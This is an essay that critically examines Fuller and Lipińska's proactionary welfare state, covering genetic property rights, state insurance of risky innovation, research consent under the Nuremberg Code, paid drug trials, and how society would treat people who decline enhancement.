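Fuller and Lipińska propose one specific way of giving ordinary people a share. They call it hedgenetics, and Scalambrino quotes the main steps. They first want the law to recognise genes as things of value that people can patent, because without regulation nobody can invoke a law against abuse. A patent normally lets an inventor exclude everyone else, so a company might gain control over a gene and shut out the person who supplied it. Fuller and Lipińska would instead give the right to the people who carry the gene. Since many people carry the same gene, they would hold the right collectively and also have a duty of "genetic stewardship". The "hedge" is meant to protect them if their genetic information changes in value.

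Suppose 10,000 people carry a rare variant that protects against heart disease, and a drug company pays them £10 million for permission to study it. They could take £1,000 each or put the money into a fund for their future care. If researchers later discovered that the variant also caused dementia, the fund would be useful, but every member would face the same increased risk, and the variant might lose its commercial value at the same time. To spread the risk properly, the group would have to pool its money with people who carried different genes, which would begin to look like national health insurance.

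David and Meredith say that this pooling "may or may not work", but they have a more basic objection to the property right. They ask why genes should be called intellectual property at all if groups hold them collectively so that the genes pass straight into the public domain and companies can't enclose them.

Fuller had given a partial answer in Savirimuthu's *Our Digital Futures*, an interview from before the book came out. He calls the idea of a genetic commons a "Trojan horse", because those who already have money and power can best exploit a resource that everyone may use freely. He would prefer the state to be the "ultimate owner, licenser and regulator". Lipińska, he says, started from the call in Michael Crichton's novel *Next* for the state to own its population's genome before companies do. Fuller adds that owning something makes people take responsibility for it.

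This separates public ownership from the public domain. A company can use what is in the public domain without paying, whereas a public owner can charge the company for a licence and refuse a harmful use. But a government could also tax the company and require the carriers' consent without making anybody the owner of a gene, so David and Meredith's objection still has force. State ownership is also dangerous, given the history of eugenics, because a state that licenses people to use their own genes might set conditions on the licence.

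Scalambrino worries that a legislature might make genes patentable but never give the patents to the people who carry the genes. American law currently prevents the patenting of natural genes, since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. If a legislature reversed this rule without settling who would own the patents, it would give companies the power over genes that Fuller and Lipińska want to deny them.

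### Losses that nobody can repay

The implant scheme is affordable because the injuries are independent. About ten volunteers get hurt, and the gains from the rest can pay for them. Suppose instead that a manufacturing fault has a 1 per cent chance of injuring all 1,000. The expected cost is still £5 million, but if the fault occurs the bill is £500 million. That would bankrupt a small private insurer but probably not a state. Fuller makes a similar point to Savirimuthu when he says that taxation gives governments a steady income even when their projects fail, while drug companies depend on what they can sell.

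States already pay for many losses that private insurers won't cover. In *The 'New Orleans effect'*, Hay (2023) describes the welfare state as collective insurance against both kinds of risk, including floods and bank runs for which people have paid no premium. Often nobody knows that the state will pay until the disaster happens. Hay expects environmental catastrophes to become more frequent and severe, driving up public debt even as governments protect people less well. Fuller's proposal would add losses from risks that people had chosen to costs that Hay already expects the state to struggle to pay.

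Some losses would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, or to learn from the experience. Robert Frodeman makes this objection in *Blank and Pitiless*, his 2020 review of Fuller's later book *Nietzschean Meditations* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argues that technology has been able to destroy humanity since the atom bomb, and that Fuller doesn't take this seriously. His example is "gray goo", a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes all life on Earth. Gray goo is speculative, but the objection applies equally to any technology that might kill everyone.

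Fuller had already offered the Breakthrough Institute the reply that, in a changing world, failing to change is itself "a formula for species extinction". He is right that refusing a technology can be dangerous. A society that banned vaccine research, for instance, would be more exposed to a pandemic. But this is a reason to compare the risk of extinction with and without each technology, which supports developing vaccines but not a machine that makes extinction more likely.

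*In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (Fuller, 2018) discusses how people could make the most of a catastrophe. Fuller borrows from Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who planned for the aftermath of a nuclear war that would kill perhaps a quarter to a half of the world's population. Fuller thinks the survivors might benefit from being free of old habits and institutions, provided that most human knowledge survived, which he admits is "not a trivial assumption". He calls this approach an "insurance policy" against a backlash that would stop innovation, but it wouldn't compensate the people killed, and it wouldn't help if nobody survived.

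Fuller could accept Frodeman's objection with little change to his proposal. He already allows precaution as a side constraint, so he could require innovators to show that a technology posed no serious threat to human survival before the state backed it. The nurse's dressing and the useful implant would easily pass that test, and the state would still have plenty of risks to underwrite.

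## Volunteering for risk as a mark of citizenship

A state that shares the losses from risky ventures still needs people to take the risks, and Fuller and Lipińska want citizens to see risk-taking as part of their role. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the book's final chapter explains how the public might become "scientifically enfranchised", taking part in research in the ordinary course of their lives. He speaks of a "right" or a "duty" to do so without choosing between them. The difference matters because only a duty would oblige someone to join a drug trial.

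### A right or a duty

In an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation published after the book, Fuller argues that everyone has a duty to take a turn as an experimental subject, even if the experiment is unlikely to help them, because everyone has benefited and will continue to benefit from experiments on other people. He takes this argument from *The Gift Relationship* (1970), a study of blood donation by the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss.

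This argument works quite well for small burdens. A woman who has taken antibiotics might fairly owe researchers an afternoon of blood tests, but it is hard to see how she could owe them a one-in-ten chance of dying. She could also pay her share through taxes that fund research. Titmuss is also a slightly awkward ally, because he was defending Britain's unpaid blood donation against the American blood trade, where many sellers were poor.

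Fuller himself worries that if a state required people to join drug trials, as it might require jury duty or military service, multinational drug companies would probably benefit most. He therefore leans towards treating participation in research as a right rather than a duty, an idea he credits to the bioethicist Sarah Chan. People who shared a condition could organise and press scientists to study it, and he offers hedgenetics as one way of doing this.

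Scalambrino quotes the book's complaint that states shield citizens from opportunities that might lead to "a substantially better state of being". Fuller and Lipińska also want the welfare state to "teach people about the risks they already take", which is a sensible idea even if one rejects the rest. David and Meredith object to the book's politics because it would let everyone steer research by investing money or their own biology, however unequal their information.

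International law already contains a right to science in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. According to *Anticipation under the human right to science* (2023), this right may give states a responsibility to anticipate the risks of science as well as its benefits. Anticipating both is more even-handed than Fuller's default.

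### What the Nuremberg Code requires

In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, Fuller argues that research ethics stops people from volunteering. He expects the real advance in enhancement to come from monitoring humans who use the treatments. But ethics codes still set a very high bar for informed consent, which he blames on the legacy of the Nuremberg trials. The only obvious reason he sees for keeping the bar so high, more than seventy years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, is the insurance premiums universities would have to pay if they lowered it.

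In 1947, American judges convicted Nazi doctors and officials of crimes that included lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges also listed ten rules for acceptable research, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Non-Consenting Adults*, is that "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must be free from force, deceit and coercion, must understand the dangers, and may leave if she feels unable to continue. Other rules limit the risk, which must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Researchers may not begin an experiment if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are also subjects.

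Fuller overlooks these limits on danger when he complains about consent. Suppose a wealthy doctor who perfectly understands an experimental brain implant volunteers to test it, knowing that it will probably kill her. Her consent is about as good as consent can be, yet the code still forbids the experiment. Fuller therefore needs an argument against the limit on danger. Weakening the consent requirements would mainly admit people who understood less than she does or were under more pressure.

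His explanation about insurance is also doubtful. In *An Ethical Path to a Covid Vaccine*, the philosopher Carl Elliott (2020) points out that American research sponsors have no legal obligation to pay for the care of people they injure. He cites a 2005 report which found that only 16 per cent of academic medical centres had a policy of paying for it. Injured subjects can still sue, so institutions do need some insurance. But a more obvious reason for strict rules is that researchers went on abusing people after Nuremberg. *Clinical trials on trial* (Obasogie, 2011) recounts how American scientists in Tuskegee, Alabama, misled hundreds of black people with syphilis and left them untreated to study how the disease progressed. The study began in 1932 and continued until 1972, although penicillin had become the standard cure in the 1940s.

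Ethics boards do let people volunteer for some dangerous research. In a challenge trial, researchers give healthy people an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which is quicker than waiting for them to catch the disease and requires far fewer subjects. When Elliott wrote, more than 26,000 people had signed up for such trials of Covid vaccines, and one estimate put the risk of death from the disease at 0.03 per cent for healthy people in their twenties. At that rate, if researchers infected 100 of them, the chance of any deaths would be about 3 per cent. In 2021 researchers in London, with an ethics committee's approval, exposed 36 young volunteers to the virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

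Fuller would let people accept "a much higher likelihood of death than most people would tolerate". If each volunteer faced a 10 per cent risk of death, a trial with 100 volunteers would kill about ten of them.

### Soldiers and research subjects

Fuller compares people who take such risks to citizens who join the army knowing that they may die. He gets the idea from *The Moral Equivalent of War*, a 1906 lecture by the American philosopher William James. James thought that war let people serve something greater than themselves and that a peaceful society would need a substitute, and Fuller proposes dangerous research for that role.

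James's own proposal was different. He wanted to draft the young, including the "gilded youths" of rich families, to work in mines, on fishing boats and on the roads. Much of this work was hard and some was dangerous, but a large part of the point was that comfortable people would do their share.

Paid drug trials distribute the burden differently. Elliott describes Phase I trials, which test a new drug's safety in healthy people. American sponsors usually pay subjects $200 to $250 a day to live in a locked unit for several weeks. At the higher rate, three weeks pays $5,250, about a fifth of the annual income of a household on $25,000. In a survey at one Pfizer site, nearly half the subjects came from households with incomes below $25,000, and only 12.5 per cent had full-time jobs.

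The sociologist Jill Fisher, whose book Elliott was reviewing, interviewed 235 subjects. One said he took part for money and "definitely not because I want to save the world". Another needed to make his parole payments or go back to prison. Staff at the trial sites told Fisher almost unanimously that the consent process had serious problems. One man had agreed to drink water containing faeces without knowing what "faeces" meant.

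Doctors used to exploit people in worse predicaments. A review in La Vie des idées of Grégoire Chamayou's history of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century medical experiments mentions condemned criminals who could win their freedom by agreeing to a dangerous experiment. Someone facing execution might give clear consent to almost anything.

Fuller can rightly reply that armies also pay their recruits, many of whom have few other options, so paying volunteers doesn't by itself invalidate his comparison with soldiers. He also concedes that his proposal might intensify the exploitation of poor people. But states usually give wounded soldiers medical care and pensions, and even Bismarck's bargain offered workers something in return for their loyalty. Fuller suggests that research institutions should bear only limited liability, and he doesn't say who would pay to support a volunteer who survived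 with severe injuries. If he wants volunteers to be treated like soldiers, he should first propose pensions for them.

Fuller's argument about recognition is stronger. Many of Fisher's subjects were so ashamed of being "lab rats" that they hid it from their friends. Public honour might change this, and Elliott himself is sympathetic to a similar idea. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1969 that subjects should embrace an experiment's purpose as their own. Elliott thinks many of the young people who signed up for Covid trials did so.

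Elliott suggests limiting those trials to unpaid volunteers. This would remove the financial pressure to take part, but the tenant with two children and no savings could never afford to earn the honour. It might be better to give her enough money to refuse. In *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, Fuller (2016) describes a universal basic income as a guaranteed capital base for people who want to experiment on themselves, but it would be at least as useful to people who don't want to.

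In the 2017 essay, Fuller suggests that someone who wants to die could enrol in a very dangerous experiment, and that society should regard this as self-sacrifice and drop the stigma attached to suicide. The comparison with soldiers fails completely here, because a soldier accepts danger but hopes to survive. A wish to die often passes, and it often comes with a treatable illness, so researchers who accepted such a person would be exploiting a crisis when they should be getting her help. Fuller would presume people capable of setting their own level of risk "until proven otherwise", but researchers who are short of subjects have little reason to look for evidence that a volunteer is not capable.

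### Honouring people who die or fail

This view rests on the third of Fuller's historical lessons, that there is more to the value of a life than living it. In the 2014 essay, Fuller says that a proactionary welfare state would give less weight to the body a person was born with and more to the legacy of her decisions. The idea has some merit, since a firefighter who dies saving a child has not simply wasted the rest of her life, and many people care more about a cause or a family than about their own survival.

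But this only shows that she may reasonably risk her own life, not that an official may decide her death would be worth it. A state that needs volunteers will be tempted to make that decision for them.

Fuller doesn't say what form the honours would take. For someone who dies, the state might support her family and put her name on the published results. Failure is a harder case. Discussing Nietzsche in FUTURES Podcast's *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020), he says that a heroic risk-taker may fail or die, and that the risk may still have been worth taking. It follows that the state should honour volunteers whose implant turned out to be useless, since they could not have known and their trial spares later patients. But it shouldn't honour researchers for experiments that could never have taught anyone anything. Someone has to identify those experiments before they begin,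 as ethics boards already try to do.

### Elliott and Searle on being used

Elliott reviewed Fuller and Lipińska's book for New Scientist in September 2014. The Genetic Literacy Project's *A manifesto for playing god with human evolution*, an excerpt from the review, quotes the book's most alarming phrases. The book's programme will need "mass surveillance and experimentation", and many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science". Fuller and Lipińska write that proactionaries might seek long-term benefits for the survivors of a revolutionary regime that permitted many harms.

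Fuller's other statements make some of this sound milder. In the Breakthrough interview, he uses "surveillance" to mean data collection by companies and agencies, and he wants people to be able to use what others learn about them. His example, however, is Facebook's experiment on the emotions of 700,000 users. Facebook hadn't asked these users, so they hadn't volunteered. Fuller thinks the company's problem was mainly rhetorical, and guesses that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had promised to share the results.

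The phrases about sacrifice are harder to read charitably. "Might well seek" could describe other proactionaries, but Fuller and Lipińska also write that "we must have the courage to adopt the role of Natural Selector". Elliott replies that they show little sign of knowing how this will sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities, whose abuse led to the present rules. *Evolution right now is in the marketplace* (Shanks, 2014) quotes the end of Elliott's review, which says that research needs strict controls precisely because powerless people have always been tempting subjects.

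Consent rules are how anyone tells a willing volunteer from a victim, which weakens a reply Fuller could make, that he wants willing volunteers and nobody in Tuskegee was one. The abuses didn't end in 1972. The Center for Genetics and Society's article describes a 1994 accusation that a South Carolina medical university had enrolled poor black women in drug-treatment research without their knowledge. Elliott's own candidates for heroism are the whistleblowers. The Hedgehog Review (2024) describes how one of them, Peter Buxtun, brought the Tuskegee study to an end, and quotes Elliott's remark that "most ethicists have never heard" of such people.

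Rick Searle, who writes the blog Utopia or Dystopia, fears that citizens would become "a very sophisticated form of lab rat". He also says that Fuller assumes, without showing, that looser rules would speed up medicine. If they did, Searle argues, the Soviet Union or China should have had some of the most advanced medicine in the world. This comparison proves little, since both countries had many other problems. In the Lifeboat essay, Fuller says that even defenders of today's ethics codes generally concede that such codes would have slowed science over the past two centuries, but he doesn't name any of these defenders.

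The challenge trials are better evidence for Fuller, because they show that accepting more danger can produce answers faster, but they give no reason to think that explaining the danger less carefully would also speed up research.

### People who never agreed

Fuller offers his second historical lesson, that values adapt, to reassure people about changes they now dislike. He adds that after cars replaced horses, catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws eventually dealt with the worst air pollution. This example weakens his case because the laws restricted an innovation, and people might have adapted less willingly without them.

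Another problem is that only the survivors can adapt. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and those people cannot come to prefer a world with cars. Later generations can truthfully say that they like the result, but the harm that produced it fell on other people.

Robert Frodeman makes a similar point in Issues in Science and Technology. Fuller thinks the industrial revolution harmed many people and was worth it. Frodeman doubts that the mill workers "would have agreed to their martyrdom" for the pleasure of future generations, and he accuses Fuller of an "Olympian" attitude to suffering. Many of the workers did choose the mills, in the sense that they needed the wages, which makes them more like Fisher's subjects than martyrs, though the children who worked beside them had even less choice.

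Fuller has a partial answer in the 2014 essay, where he measures progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept risk. By that standard the mills were a poor example of progress, and he can ask the next generation to do better. But he doesn't always keep to it. Replying to critics in 2015, he said that he was "with Stalin" about omelettes and broken eggs, and that people should plan to compensate those they harm. He also compared his attitude to political violence to that of the military, which regrets collateral damage but accepts that it may happen. The victims of collateral damage, however, are civilians who haven't volunteered for the risk. Searle took up the argument in Utopia or Dystopia's *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, using the Soviet Union under Stalin to ask how far transhumanists should rely on a revolutionary state or accept violence.

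### People who decline

Some people will want neither the experiments nor the enhancements they produce. In the 2014 interview, Fuller called these people a bigger concern than jobs lost to robots. He worried about how society would respond to those who wished to stay unenhanced but still claimed ordinary human dignity, and said "we need to keep our eye on" their fate.

Fuller sounded much harsher a year later in *We May Look Crazy to Them, But They Look Like Zombies* (2015). The essay describes people who expect to live no more than 100 years, think this desirable, and believe that bigger changes usually do more harm than good. To a transhumanist, he writes, such people are zombies. He says that one can kill zombies, avoid them or help them to be fully alive, and that most of his readers would find the last option the most palatable. The rest of the essay discusses how to persuade people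 to want longer lives.

In *Politics as Zombie Warfare*, the philosopher David Roden, writing as turingcop, objected that this betrays the humanism transhumanists claim to extend. Humanists value reason, so they must treat their opponents as people who might be persuaded by a better argument and might have one themselves, which is impossible with a zombie. Roden thinks the objection holds even if transhumanists choose persuasion, because they have already decided that the other side can't be right. He adds that a rational person might accept a shorter life for something else, such as settling in space. Fuller should find that hard to dispute, since he praises volunteers for doing much the same.

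Fuller replied to other critics, in the comments under his essay, that he had been ironic. He said he was showing transhumanists that, since they call themselves the great defenders of life, they ought to see everyone else as the walking dead. He also said he wanted a liberalism that tolerates a wider range of lives. This is a fair defence against some readers' charge that he was calling for murder. It is less useful as an account of how to treat people who decline, because he doesn't say which step in the zombie argument he rejects.

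People who refuse enhancement could fare badly even if nobody insults them. Thomas (2024) observes in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that if enhancement is a matter of individual choice, others can hold people responsible for the consequences of refusing it. An insurer might charge a woman more for turning down a treatment that prevents heart disease, and a government might blame her if she became ill. Fuller accepts part of this worry. He told the FUTURES Podcast that transhumanism needs some idea of a welfare state to avoid exaggerating existing differences.

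In the same conversation he described a republic as a society of equals in which people typically earn citizenship by reaching a certain standard. He didn't say the standard should include taking risks for science, and his comparison with soldiers suggests it shouldn't. Countries with volunteer armies give veterans medals and pensions, but civilians who never enlisted have the same right to vote.
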